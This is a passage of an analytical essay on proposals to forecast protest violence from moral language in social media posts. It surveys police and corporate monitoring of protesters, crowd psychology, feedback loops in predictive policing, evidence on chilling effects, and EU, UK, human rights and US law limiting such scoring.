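The best-known American vendor was Geofeedia, a Chicago company that let police see public posts by location. In October 2016, Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California published records showing that Twitter, Facebook and Instagram had given the company access to users' data. In an email to one police department, quoted by Common Dreams (2016), a Geofeedia representative boasted that the product had covered the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, "with great success". Police there had killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in 2014.

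According to The Verge (2016), police used Geofeedia during the protests over Freddie Gray's death, and ran Instagram posts through face recognition to find protesters with outstanding warrants. The Baltimore study's hourly arrest count would include people arrested this way, even if their warrants were for missing a court date over an unrelated offence. More posts would also have given police more photographs to check, so online activity could have preceded arrests without any violence.

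It is unclear how much this affected the study. The Washington Times (2016) identifies the force as the Baltimore County police, which is separate from the city police whose arrests Mooijman and Hoover counted, so the county's arrests may not be in their data. A reanalysis could exclude any arrests on old warrants.

After the ACLU reported its findings, Instagram and Facebook cut off Geofeedia's access, and Twitter soon suspended it too (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2016). In 2017 Facebook and Instagram barred developers from using their data to build surveillance tools. Twitter's developer rules, which X inherited, forbid using its data to monitor sensitive events such as protests and rallies.

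These rules left room for Dataminr, which scans public posts and sends customers alerts about breaking events. Twitter once owned a small stake in the company. In 2020 Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that Dataminr had alerted police to the times and places of peaceful protests over George Floyd's killing. Dataminr replied that it sends news alerts and does not carry out surveillance, and Twitter agreed. The distinction has some merit, because an alert about a fire on a protest route helps everyone and need not name anybody. But repeated alerts about where peaceful people are gathering give police much the same information as Geofeedia's map.

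Platforms can enforce their rules only against companies that depend on them for data. They have less control over a contractor whose staff read public pages, or over agents who use false accounts. Common Dreams reports on leaked documents about "masked engagement", a DHS programme in which agents assume false identities on social media.

The cases differ in what the authority or vendor used to pick out posts and people.

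| Case | What singled out posts or people | Did software score moral or emotional language? |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia bulletin | Analysts' reading of posts and news | None reported |
| Orange County bulletin | Analysts' reading, and officers' observation at meetings | None reported |
| ICE work statement | Platforms, keywords, names, places and faces | Yes: tone and emotions |
| Tangles | Chosen accounts, faces and watch lists | Yes: sentiment |
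| Geofeedia | Location, and faces in Baltimore | None reported in the protest cases |
| Dataminr | Posts about events | None reported |
| John Catt's records | Officers' observation | No |
| Coronation arrests | Police intelligence and objects people carried | None reported |
| Tianjin petitioners | Records of past complaints | None reported |

Of the cases in the table, only the ICE work statement and Tangles involve software that scores feeling, and neither scores moral judgement as the Baltimore classifier did. Police can already monitor protest in many ways without the method that Mooijman and Hoover proposed. The danger of adding it is that its scores can make a hunch about angry people look like a measurement.

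### Companies that watched their own critics

Companies also gather intelligence about people who protest against them. During the 2016 protests at Standing Rock, North Dakota, against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, the pipeline's developer hired the security firm TigerSwan. Internal reports that The Intercept published in 2017 show that the firm's staff monitored the protesters' social media, sent people into their camps and passed information to police. The staff described the movement as an insurgency with a strong religious component and compared its members to jihadist fighters. TigerSwan's analysts treated the protesters' moral claims about sacred water as a sign of danger.

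In 2020 Vice reported that Amazon's security analysts had tracked trade unions and environmental groups in Europe, including Greta Thunberg's movement Fridays for Future. Amazon said that, like any responsible business, it maintains security to protect its staff, buildings and stock. Business Insider (2020) reported that Whole Foods, the supermarket chain Amazon owns, scored its stores on the risk that workers would unionise, which is lawful and peaceful. The scores used measures such as staff turnover, racial diversity, distance to the nearest union office and staff surveys. Whole Foods said that most of its workers preferred to deal with the company directly.

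### How policing changes a crowd

A forecast of violence can change how police treat a crowd, and their conduct affects whether there is violence. The main research on this comes from the social psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury. Reicher studied a 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol, England, which began after police raided a café. He found that people attacked police and their vehicles but mostly left homes and local shops alone, and that they roughly agreed on the riot's boundaries. These findings were hard to reconcile with the old idea that people in crowds lose their reason.

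Stott, Drury and Reicher later worked out a model of how a peaceful crowd can turn violent.

1. People arrive in separate groups with different aims, and most of them reject violence.
2. Police see the crowd as a single threat and treat everybody alike, for example by blocking all the exits or charging.
3. People who expected to protest lawfully find themselves under attack, and decide that the police are acting unjustly.
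4. Separate groups begin to see themselves as one crowd with a common opponent.
5. Resistance starts to look like self-defence, and those who wanted a fight gain influence.
6. Police take the resistance as proof that they were right about the crowd.

Stott and Drury used this sequence to explain the 1990 riot in London against the poll tax, a flat-rate local charge. The third and fourth steps resemble moralization and moral convergence, but they happen in the street within an hour or so, and the police help cause them. If the hospital march followed this course, Thursday's posts would be a poor basis for a forecast, because the wrong that united the marchers had not yet happened when the posts were written.

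The evidence for the model comes largely from interviews, observation and film of particular events. People who have fought the police have a motive to say that the police started it, although the researchers compared their accounts with other records. For the 2004 European football championship in Portugal, Stott and colleagues helped one of the country's police forces plan a low-profile approach, in which officers in ordinary uniform talked to fans and riot squads stayed out of sight. There was almost no disorder among England fans in the areas that force controlled. Two riots broke out in the resort of Albufeira, where a different police force used more forceful tactics. The result is what the model predicts, but the places and the fans also differed, so this was not a controlled experiment.

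Johnetta Elzie, who helped organise the Ferguson protests, told Complex (2016) about a similar effect of monitoring. She said that when she announced she would be at a protest, police became "extremely aggressive towards everyone", so she mostly stopped announcing it. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, monitoring can make protests more dangerous and remove the public announcements that forecasters find most useful.

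### Forecasts that corrupt their own record

Heavy policing can make a forecast look accurate even if the crowd's behaviour does not change. Suppose 100 officers at an ordinary march make 10 arrests for minor offences. After many moral posts about a similar march trigger an alert, the city sends 200 officers, who notice more offences and make 18 arrests. If the developers retrain their model on arrests, it will link moral posts to nearly twice as many arrests. The model will then give the next such march a higher risk score, and the city may send 300 officers.

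*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) presents a mathematical model of software that sends patrols to districts according to the ordinary crimes that earlier patrols discovered. In this model, a district with only slightly more crime than another eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Protest forecasts could make the same error whenever they use arrests as a proxy for violence, as the Baltimore study did.

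An effective response distorts the record in the other direction, by making the system look less accurate than it is. Suppose a system flags 90 marches, of which 30 would turn violent, and police liaison officers talk to the organisers of all 90. If those conversations prevent violence at half of the 30, only 15 flagged marches will turn violent. The system's precision will appear to have fallen from 33% to 17%, and the city might cancel it even though it was working.

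Researchers could separate these effects in two stages. First, they could measure accuracy by sealing the forecasts, so that no commander saw them, and comparing them with what happened. Then they could randomly assign some flagged marches a mild response, such as liaison officers or medics, and compare injuries there with injuries at the other flagged marches. Only the second stage would test claim 5. Nobody appears to have run either stage for forecasts based on moral language. Injuries, taken from hospital or ambulance records, would be a better outcome measure than arrests, which depend more directly on police decisions.

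### Warnings that authorities missed

Police still have reason to pay attention to what people post, because they have a duty to protect marchers, opponents and bystanders. American agencies failed in that duty on 6 January 2021, when about 140 police officers were injured in the attack on the Capitol and an officer shot one of the rioters dead.

*Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report by Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, describes many of the warnings that federal agencies had before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In December 2020 the FBI received a tip that the Proud Boys planned to kill people in Washington, and users of pro-Trump forums were sharing maps of the Capitol's tunnels. Only days before the attack, the FBI switched its social media monitoring contractor from Dataminr to ZeroFox. The useful warnings were about particular groups, plans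 and places. The agencies already knew that millions of people were angry about the election, and a nationwide count of moral words would only have confirmed it.

Restraint also has risks. The DHS inspector general reported in 2022 that some of the department's intelligence analysts had seen threatening posts and hesitated to report them. They had faced criticism for their reports on the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, where the department had collected information on journalists, and were unsure what they were allowed to write. Monitoring that includes lawful critics can therefore weaken protection later, because the resulting scandal makes analysts wary of reporting real threats.

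An independent review for the city of Charlottesville, published by the lawyer Timothy Heaphy in December 2017, found that police had known violence was likely at the rally but had failed to keep the two sides apart, and that officers had stood by while people fought. Later on the day of the rally, a far-right protester drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. A more accurate forecast would have given commanders little new information. They needed barriers between the groups, officers with orders to step in, and a closed street where the crowd was walking.

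## Chilling effects on speech and protest

Monitoring can discourage people from speaking or protesting at every march, including those the software never flags, because people who know that police are counting their posts may say less or stay at home. This chilling effect can therefore reach more people than a bad response to a forecast, which harms those at one march. Claim 6 is that the harm a forecast avoids outweighs the chilling effect, so it matters how large the effect is and whom it falls on.

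The chilling effect, in which fear of the authorities makes people give up lawful speech or assembly, is only one cause of silence. Suppose four residents of the hospital town post nothing on Thursday. The first drafted the threat to break Councillor Reed's legs but deleted it because he feared arrest, so the law deterred a crime, as intended. The second supports the closure but keeps quiet because her neighbours would be furious, and she would do so even if the town had no police. The third never discusses politics online because he likes his privacy. The fourth wanted to write that the closure is unjust, but thought the police might put her on a list. Only the fourth case is a chilling effect, but a researcher who counts posts cannot tell the four apart.

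Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, contrasts two explanations of the fear behind chilling effects. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer traced it in 1978 to vague laws, because people who can't tell exactly what a law forbids also avoid things it allows. Daniel Solove later argued that people under surveillance also worry about embarrassment, or about officials labelling them as deviant, even without a threat of prosecution. Both explanations would apply to a system that counts moral language, because the public wouldn't know which words it counts and people could add to the count without breaking any law.

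### Reading, posting and answering under surveillance

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. To see whether people then avoided sensitive subjects, Penney picked 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords DHS used in monitoring the media. The keywords included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "radicalism". Penney added up the articles' views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted an equation of this form:

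views in month t = a + b·t + c·(after) + d·(months since June 2013) + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. Here b is the trend before the disclosures, c is the sudden change when they happened, and d is the change in the trend.

Views dropped immediately by about 24%, and the monthly trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views to a loss of about 26,000. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, which drew very heavy traffic during two wars in Gaza. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that month, so only about 10 points of the drop are specific to these articles. Penney also compared 30 of the articles online raters found most sensitive with articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views, and the infrastructure articles lost about 2%.

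This evidence comes from the behaviour of people who didn't know that anyone would study them, but it has weaknesses. The lasting decline disappears when Penney puts the Hamas article back, although the sudden drop remains. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably led people to read articles about terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the drop may be a return to normal, and a comparison with articles about bridges can't rule that out. Penney also measured only reading, and people who avoid an article on dirty bombs might still protest about an unrelated issue.

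In a 2015 Pew survey cited by Strategic Study India (2016), 13% of the Americans who knew about the disclosures said they had avoided certain terms online, and 14% said they were having more conversations face to face instead of by phone.

Communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied how surveillance combines with social pressure. She started from the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who think they hold a minority view are less likely to state it publicly, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that she showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes in Iraq, some of whom had first read a reminder of government monitoring. Among people who supported surveillance, the reminder made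 those who felt they were in the minority less willing to speak and those who felt they were in the majority more willing. The pattern was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance.

Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about a single post, and 255 participants are few for a result that depends on a combination of the reminder, the perceived majority and the participant's attitude. If the result holds, monitoring would make a town look more united online than it is, which would distort the moral convergence on which Mooijman and Hoover's theory depends.

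In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) used a much larger sample and recorded what participants did. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, randomly assigning them to read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, to read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or to read neither. The survey then asked everyone whether certain things were justified, including taking part in protests for political change, and offered "prefer not to answer" as an option.

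In the control group, 28.6% declined to answer the question about protest, compared with about 32.5% of those who had read the reminder. The reminder raised refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points across three sensitive questions, but did not change refusals on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. The privacy assurance had no detectable effect, so a police force may not be able to undo a chilling effect by promising to respect people's privacy. However, Karpa notes that the assurance may have been the weaker message.

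The survey question asks for a moral judgement about protest, and the reminder made people less willing to give one in either direction. The share answering "justified" fell by 2.5 points, and the share answering "not justified" fell by 1.4. The experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder, not the total chilling effect, because the control group also lived in a country where the authorities had arrested thousands during the protests of January 2022.

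In 2020 Turkey required social media companies to open local offices and hand over users' data on request. *Legal Threats and Online Dissent* (Magesan, Morales and Muço, 2026) followed more than 700 Twitter users and 7 million posts. After the law took effect, public critics of the government and political exiles posted 15% to 20% fewer tweets, relative to groups the law was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. The platforms had hardly complied, so the critics were reacting to enforcement they expected.

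### Activists and visa holders

The evidence on protest itself comes mostly from people's own accounts. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 44 opposition members, journalists and human rights defenders, 12 in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They described choosing their words carefully, and one Ugandan who had once spoken plainly on television said "now I have to talk in parables". Some avoided anyone they thought the state was watching. Many no longer trusted their colleagues, any of whom might be an informer. A Zimbabwean activist said they had resorted to small demonstrations among trusted friends instead of organising big ones.

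These are self-reports of behaviour, and there was no comparison group of activists free of surveillance. Both states also detain and mistreat their opponents, so it is unclear from the interviews how much of the fear comes from surveillance and how much from this violence. Murray and colleagues point to milder parallels in Britain, where landowners who had let anti-fracking protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after police contacted them.

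In the United States, the best-documented recent cases involve foreign academics. In 2025 the government began revoking visas and detaining noncitizens over pro-Palestinian activism, and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued. In September, after a nine-day trial, a federal judge ruled that officials had adopted an unlawful policy. The government denies this and has appealed.

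AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) summarises the judge's findings. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent US resident, had stopped attending protests, signing open letters and pursuing some research on Palestine. The judge found that the policy had also deterred two other professors from attending protests and signing public letters. Some AAUP members joined online meetings with their cameras off. The brief presents one side's case, but the judge found the witnesses credible and, according to the brief, the government does not contest the factual findings. The professors feared deportation, which is a far heavier penalty than being put on a list, so they probably reacted more strongly than citizens would to having their posts counted for moral language.

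In October 2025 three trade unions sued over a programme that, according to EFF, the digital rights group representing them, uses AI to search visa holders' social media for unwelcome opinions. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reports a survey of members of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents many university staff, and the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Among respondents who knew of the programme, over 60% in the UAW and over 30% in the CWA said they had changed how they used social media. According to EFF's *Let's Sue the Government!*, members reported deleting posts and whole accounts, and the content they most often changed was criticism of the administration. The unions were preparing a lawsuit and members chose whether to respond, so the percentages probably overstate the effect among all members.

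### Doubts about the evidence

Solove himself described the basic difficulty in measuring a chilling effect. If courts accept people's word that fear silenced them, anyone can claim it, but people often can't prove what they would otherwise have said. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups. Karpa chose at random which participants read the reminder, so there was no need to know what any one of them would otherwise have answered.

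Self-reports may also exaggerate chilling effects, since people often say they care about privacy and then share freely. Murray and colleagues reply that interviewees in two countries described remarkably similar effects. But the researchers chose interviewees the same way in both countries, and none of them had left politics altogether. A better reply is that studies of behaviour also find chilling effects, though smaller ones than the union survey suggests.

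The effects may also fade, as they did in Turkey. Magesan and colleagues suggest that such laws may lose their force when people see no enforcement. If so, the effects may also fade for people whom police watch but never approach. They may last longer under the forecasting proposal, because a forecast can reduce violence only if police act on it, and every visit or arrest that people hear about may renew the fear.

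Finally, surveillance can provoke people instead of silencing them. Karpa cites research in which people found ways round website blocks and became more interested in the blocked content. Pan, Xu and Xu argue that governments charge critics with ordinary crimes partly to avoid a backlash. In their survey experiment, disguising repression in this way made a dissident seem less moral and made people less willing to protest on the dissident's behalf. Open repression can therefore provoke more opposition than disguised repression. But defiance by a few people doesn't make up for the silence of others. The angriest may march in greater numbers while the cautious stay at home, so the crowd could be as large as before and more willing to fight.

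Even a small chilling effect can matter, because monitoring reaches so many people. Suppose it keeps 1% of people away from 1,000 marches that would each have drawn 5,000. Then 50,000 people would give up a lawful protest. At the Black Lives Matter base rate of 5.7%, 57 of the marches would turn violent, and the hypothetical system that catches 80% of violent protests would flag about 46. If police prevented violence at half of those, which nobody has shown they could, about 2,200 people would stay home for each violent march prevented. With a 0.1% effect, about 220 would. No study has measured the percentage for this kind of monitoring, so nobody can yet say whether claim 6 is true.

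### Moral words as grounds for suspicion

In the American deportation cases, officials treated moral words as evidence. According to the AAUP brief, Armstrong, the State Department official who approved visa revocations, thought that calling Israel an "apartheid state" or a "racist endeavor" could be grounds for deportation. Both phrases are moral language because they condemn something as wrong. Armstrong also approved the revocation for Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an opinion article critical of her university's president, even though DHS had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for terrorism, according to a memo. Officials made these judgements one file at a time, but with software that scores moral language, they could apply the same kind of suspicion to millions of posts.

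Protesters and religious congregations routinely use moral language. In a 1963 letter defending nonviolent protest, written from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, Martin Luther King wrote that "injustice anywhere is a threat to justice everywhere".

Two marches against a hospital's closure, one led by churches and the other by a commuters' group, might differ only in the language the marchers use.

| | Church march | Commuter march |
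|---|---|---|
| Typical post | "It is a sin to turn away the sick. Walk with us, and raise your hand to no one." | "The next emergency unit is 38 minutes away. Meet at ten and bring water." |
| Marchers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Posts beforehand | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts counted as moral | 600 | 50 |
| Chance of violence | 5% | 5% |
| Alert at 300 moral posts | Yes | No |

Both marches carry the same risk of violence, so the alert doesn't help police predict it here. Yet police send extra officers only to the church march and ask questions only about its organisers. If those officers treat the crowd as a threat, that march may become more likely to turn violent.

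The evidence does not show whether marches with more moral language are more violent on average. If they are, a defender of the system could object that the example wrongly assumes that flagging the churches is a mistake. But peaceful congregations would still be penalised for the conduct of other groups that use similar words. A better defence is to compare each group with its own past, so that 600 moral posts from the churches would raise no alarm if they always write that way. This would remove the constant penalty on religious speech, but it would not help when a peaceful group's moral language surges, as it probably would in the week the council votes to close the hospital.

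Someone who plans to throw bricks can also change their wording more easily than a minister who believes the closure is a sin. The first can write like the commuters and still carry out the plan, but the minister can't make the same point without calling the closure a sin.

### When people change their words

The forecast gets worse if people respond to monitoring by softening their language or moving to private channels, and this can happen quickly. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, 41% of 342,650 Twitter users in one collection deleted tweets, deleted their accounts or hid their posts from the public, which removed 18% of the tweets posted after the coup. The figures come from the 2017 paper *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*, as summarised by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting round censorship.

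How much a forecast worsens depends on which groups change their language. If only groups planning violence learn to avoid moral words, and the imaginary system catches 40% of violent protests instead of 80%, its precision falls from about 33% to about 19%. If peaceful groups also soften their words to the same degree, the system wrongly flags 5% of nonviolent protests instead of 10%. Its precision then stays at about 33%, but it still misses 60% of the violent protests. Police could lower the alert threshold to catch more of them, but this would also cause more false alarms.

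Retraining the software would only partly help. Parables are hard for a classifier to score, and face-to-face conversations leave nothing to collect. A fall in moral posts could also mislead police into thinking a town had calmed down when people had only become careful. Karpa describes the same problem for authoritarian governments, which censor and control the media and then don't know what their citizens think.

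Police might try to follow people into private channels, and activists in parts of Africa suspect they already do. Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights group, says in a report quoted by GhanaWeb (2025) that WhatsApp and Signal are compromised, "likely through malware or spyware", and that this disrupts organising. When organisers retreat into small trusted circles, they find it harder to recruit stewards or agree a route with the police. Protests without organisers appear more likely to turn violent, so monitoring could increase the risk it is meant to detect.

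### Who bears the cost

Murray and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are strongest at the margins of society, among people who feel opposed to the state or cut off from it. They cite Arshad Ali's research on American Muslims, which found that the presence of informers destroyed trust and closed off places where people had felt safe talking about politics. A detector that misclassifies text in a minority's dialect would add to these effects by flagging members of that minority more often.

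In Kazakhstan, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media but by only 0.9 points among those who didn't. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which topics are dangerous. But people who didn't follow foreign media were already more likely to refuse, so their small response to the reminder doesn't necessarily mean they felt free to speak.

Responses to the American union survey differed greatly by immigration status. Among noncitizens who knew of the monitoring, over 80% of UAW respondents and over 40% of CWA respondents said they had changed their online activity. Noncitizens also have fewer ways to adapt. According to ILRC, an American immigration law centre, the State Department extended its checks of applicants' online presence to more types of visa from 30 March 2026, and told those applicants to set all their social media profiles to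 public. Unlike citizens, these applicants can't make their accounts private without disobeying that instruction.

The chilling effect also extends beyond politics. The EFF reports that one union member decided not to report a wage theft claim because of fears about the surveillance programme.

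## Legal limits and proposed safeguards

Laws that might limit forecasts of protest violence apply very differently to software that scores a place and software that scores a person. Suppose the police in the hospital town buy both kinds from one company. The city score uses a count of moral posts to estimate each day how likely a protest in the town is to turn violent. The organiser scores estimate how likely each of the twelve people who run the campaign's accounts is to commit a violent offence, based on that person's posts and online contacts. The table shows how the laws would probably apply to each product.

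| Body of law | City score | Organiser scores |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on predicting offences | Outside the ban | Banned if they rest only on profiling |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Probably none | Apply to any version that escapes the ban, from December 2027 |
| EU data protection rules for police | Apply to the collection of posts | Apply, with stricter conditions |
| European human rights rulings | Limit what police may do with the score | Limit that, and how long police keep the files |
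| US federal law | Almost no limit | Suspicion required in some shared databases |
| US local surveillance ordinances | Council approval, where a city has such a law | The same |

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban is meant to ensure that authorities judge people on what they do, not on what software predicts.

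The ban does not cover the city score because the score does not assess individuals. According to the Commission, the ban also does not cover software that rates areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, even when police use the ratings to decide where to patrol. However, if officers add an area's score to one person's profile, the Commission treats the combined system as making a prediction about that person.

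A system outside the ban may still be "high-risk", a category that carries duties such as testing and human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that predicts risk areas at mass events is not high-risk if it profiles nobody and uses only geographical and other non-personal data, or the density of the crowd. The Commission's examples are sports events and concerts, and it does not mention protests in that passage.

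The city score does not fit that description neatly, because it starts from posts by identifiable people. The company would argue that profiling means using personal data to evaluate a person, while its product evaluates a city. That is probably right if the software discards each post after counting it. If it stores the label "moral" or "angry" beside the account name, it has begun to evaluate the writer. Whether the high-risk duties apply could therefore depend on a storage setting that nobody outside the company can see.

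The Commission adds that event software able to recognise anger would be high-risk under a different heading, emotion recognition. The Act limits that heading to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would cover a camera system that detects rage on marchers' faces but not a classifier that detects it in their posts.

The organiser scores are much closer to the ban because they use organisers' posts and contacts to predict offences by named people. The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, so the company could add some other fact about each organiser and argue that the ban does not apply. The Commission anticipates this argument and writes that any extra element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". An organiser's post telling people to bring bricks would probably qualify, because it is a verifiable fact linked to a crime, but her attendance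 at earlier peaceful marches should not.

The company could more easily avoid the ban by changing what the score claims to predict. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include police software that uses sentiment, posting patterns and networks to flag users for possible extremist affiliation. The Commission treats this as profiling but does not list it as banned. If the company renamed its product "extremism risk", the same posts could produce the same list of twelve names, and the product could be subject to legal duties instead of a ban.

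The Act leaves other gaps that matter for protest:

- The ban covers criminal offences only. In some countries, blocking a road or marching without notice is an administrative offence.
- It covers a company that acts for the police or under a legal duty to assess crime risks. It generally does not cover a company that scores its own critics to protect its business, as a pipeline developer might.
- The whole Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission has not explained where national security ends and law enforcement begins. Officials often describe political violence as both.

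The high-risk duties for police systems have also been delayed. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, following a Commission proposal in November 2025. Systems that police already use by then need not comply until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly, so a force that bought a high-risk system today could use it for more than three and a half years without meeting those duties.

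The 2030 deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities appears to cover only systems already in use, because the clause that sets it is in a paragraph about those systems. A police force that first uses such a system in 2028 would probably have to comply immediately. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, lists the deadline as new and as applying to all such systems, but the 2024 Act contained the same date.

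### Data protection rules for police

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 already applies, including to the city score, because collecting posts from named accounts is processing personal data even if the output is a single number. Police may process data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs only when strictly necessary and with safeguards for the people concerned. They also need a legal basis, such as a national law or the person having manifestly made the data public.

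Public posts may well meet the condition about publicity. Strict necessity is harder to establish, because a police force can hardly show that it needs every resident's posts when no one has shown that counting moral language in them forecasts violence better than a list of planned counter-protests. The lack of good forecasting studies is therefore a legal as well as a scientific argument against the city score.

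The directive also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and it forbids profiling that discriminates on grounds such as religion or political opinion. The church marchers in the previous section could argue that they were profiled in this way, since the software flagged their march for its religious vocabulary. Britain kept similar rules for police in its Data Protection Act 2018, but the AI Act does not apply to British police.

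Companies that collect posts to sell to the police have separate obligations. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million. Clearview sells face searches built on scraped photographs, and it had argued that overworked police forces needed its database. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority held that a private company cannot rely on society's interest in fighting crime as its own legal ground.

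### Human rights law on protest and detention

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly in the countries that have ratified it. *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* gives the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of that right, which carries authority but does not bind courts as a treaty does. The committee accepts that surveillance technology can detect threats of violence and protect the public, but warns that it can also discourage people from exercising their rights.

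Three of its principles bear on the city score. Authorities should presume that an assembly is peaceful. Their approach must in principle be content-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with software that issues alerts when people call something unjust. And to treat participants' conduct as violent, authorities need credible evidence about those particular participants, such as incitement likely to cause violence or a plan to use it. A count for a whole city cannot provide that evidence, however accurate it is.

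The committee also defines violence more narrowly than a forecaster probably would. Pushing, shoving and blocked traffic do not count, and violence by police or opponents does not make an assembly non-peaceful. If the model predicts trouble at the hospital march because a rival group may attack it, the state has a duty to protect the marchers. Legal protection also covers organising and publicising a march online, which includes much of what the software analyses.

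A police force could reasonably argue that counting posts restricts nobody, though the committee treats monitoring social media to learn who takes part in protests as a possible breach of privacy. Using the score to ban a march does restrict people, and the committee does not accept an unspecified risk of violence as a ground for prohibition.

Clément Voule, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, tried to turn such principles into police practice. He worked with the UN's drugs and crime office and its human rights office on the *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (Voule, 2024). A separate part of the same toolkit covers digital technology. In the Geneva Academy's *Experts Address Human Rights Challenges*, Voule explains that the work was done because there was no clear global framework for such technology at assemblies. The protocol is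 only guidance, and police forces face no penalty for ignoring it.

Courts have said more about what police may do to people after a warning of disruption. On the day of Prince William's wedding in 2011, London police had intelligence that people were using social media to plan disruption. They arrested people they expected to disrupt the celebrations, held them for two and a half to five and a half hours, and released them without charge. The UK Supreme Court upheld the detentions in *Hicks* in 2017, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2019.

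That ruling gives police more room than many protesters would like, but the European court had set conditions in a 2018 case about football fans in Denmark. The expected offence must be concrete and specific, and the authorities must show that the person would in all likelihood have taken part in it. British law also requires officers to believe that a breach of the peace is imminent. A city score on Thursday could not meet these tests, because it does not identify any individual and concerns an event two days away. An organiser score does identify a person, but 97% of the people the imaginary software flagged in the earlier example were peaceful, so a flag falls far short of showing that someone would "in all likelihood" take part in an offence.

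In 2003 police stopped three coaches of anti-war protesters on their way to an air base at Fairford, England, and escorted almost everyone back to London because they expected some passengers to cause trouble. The House of Lords held this unlawful in *Laporte* (2006) because no breach of the peace was imminent and the police had treated peaceful passengers like the suspected troublemakers. Turning back a whole march because of its score would repeat that mistake.

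The leading ruling on police files is *Catt*, which concerned a peace campaigner on the police watch list. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had reason to collect such information, but found that keeping his records breached his right to private life because they revealed political opinions, he posed no threat, and no rule set a definite time limit. The company selling organiser scores could get around part of this judgment by adding an expiry date, but it would still have to explain why the police needed a score for a campaigner who posed no threat.

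### United States law

American law protects speech from punishment much more strongly than from observation. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Nearly all posts counted as moral language are protected under that test. Even the invented post about bringing bricks on Saturday might not qualify as incitement if its author wrote it on Thursday, although prosecutors could consider other offences, such as conspiracy.

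*Brandenburg* does not stop police from reading the posts, and courts do not generally treat reading public posts as a search that needs a warrant. People who object to being watched also have trouble getting courts to hear their claims. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the US Army's monitoring of lawful political activity because the plaintiffs complained only of a chilling effect, not of a specific harm or threat of harm. The professors who sued over visa revocations had a stronger case because deportation is a specific harm. Residents whose posts are only counted toward a city's score would have a much weaker one. The July 2026 suit over files on people who document ICE operations may show how much being the subject of a file strengthens a claim.

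A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, governs criminal intelligence databases that agencies share using certain federal grants. An agency may enter a person only on reasonable suspicion of criminal conduct, and may not record political or religious views unless they relate directly to that conduct. It must review or delete entries within five years. Scores for individual organisers based on their moral posts would not meet the reasonable suspicion standard. The regulation would usually not cover a score for a whole city, because it is not information about an individual. Police can also avoid the regulation by keeping the scores in a database of their own or by calling them tips instead of intelligence.

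New York City's police work under the Handschu guidelines, which came from the 1985 settlement of a lawsuit over police surveillance of political groups. The lawyer Barbara Handschu and others had filed the suit in 1971. A court relaxed the guidelines after the September 2001 attacks. They let officers do general research online on the same terms as the public, but this does not include searching for people by name, except incidentally. This rule would allow something like the city score and require further justification for the organiser scores. However, it was written for searches by individual officers, and software that reads every post in the city without searching for anyone's name could satisfy it.

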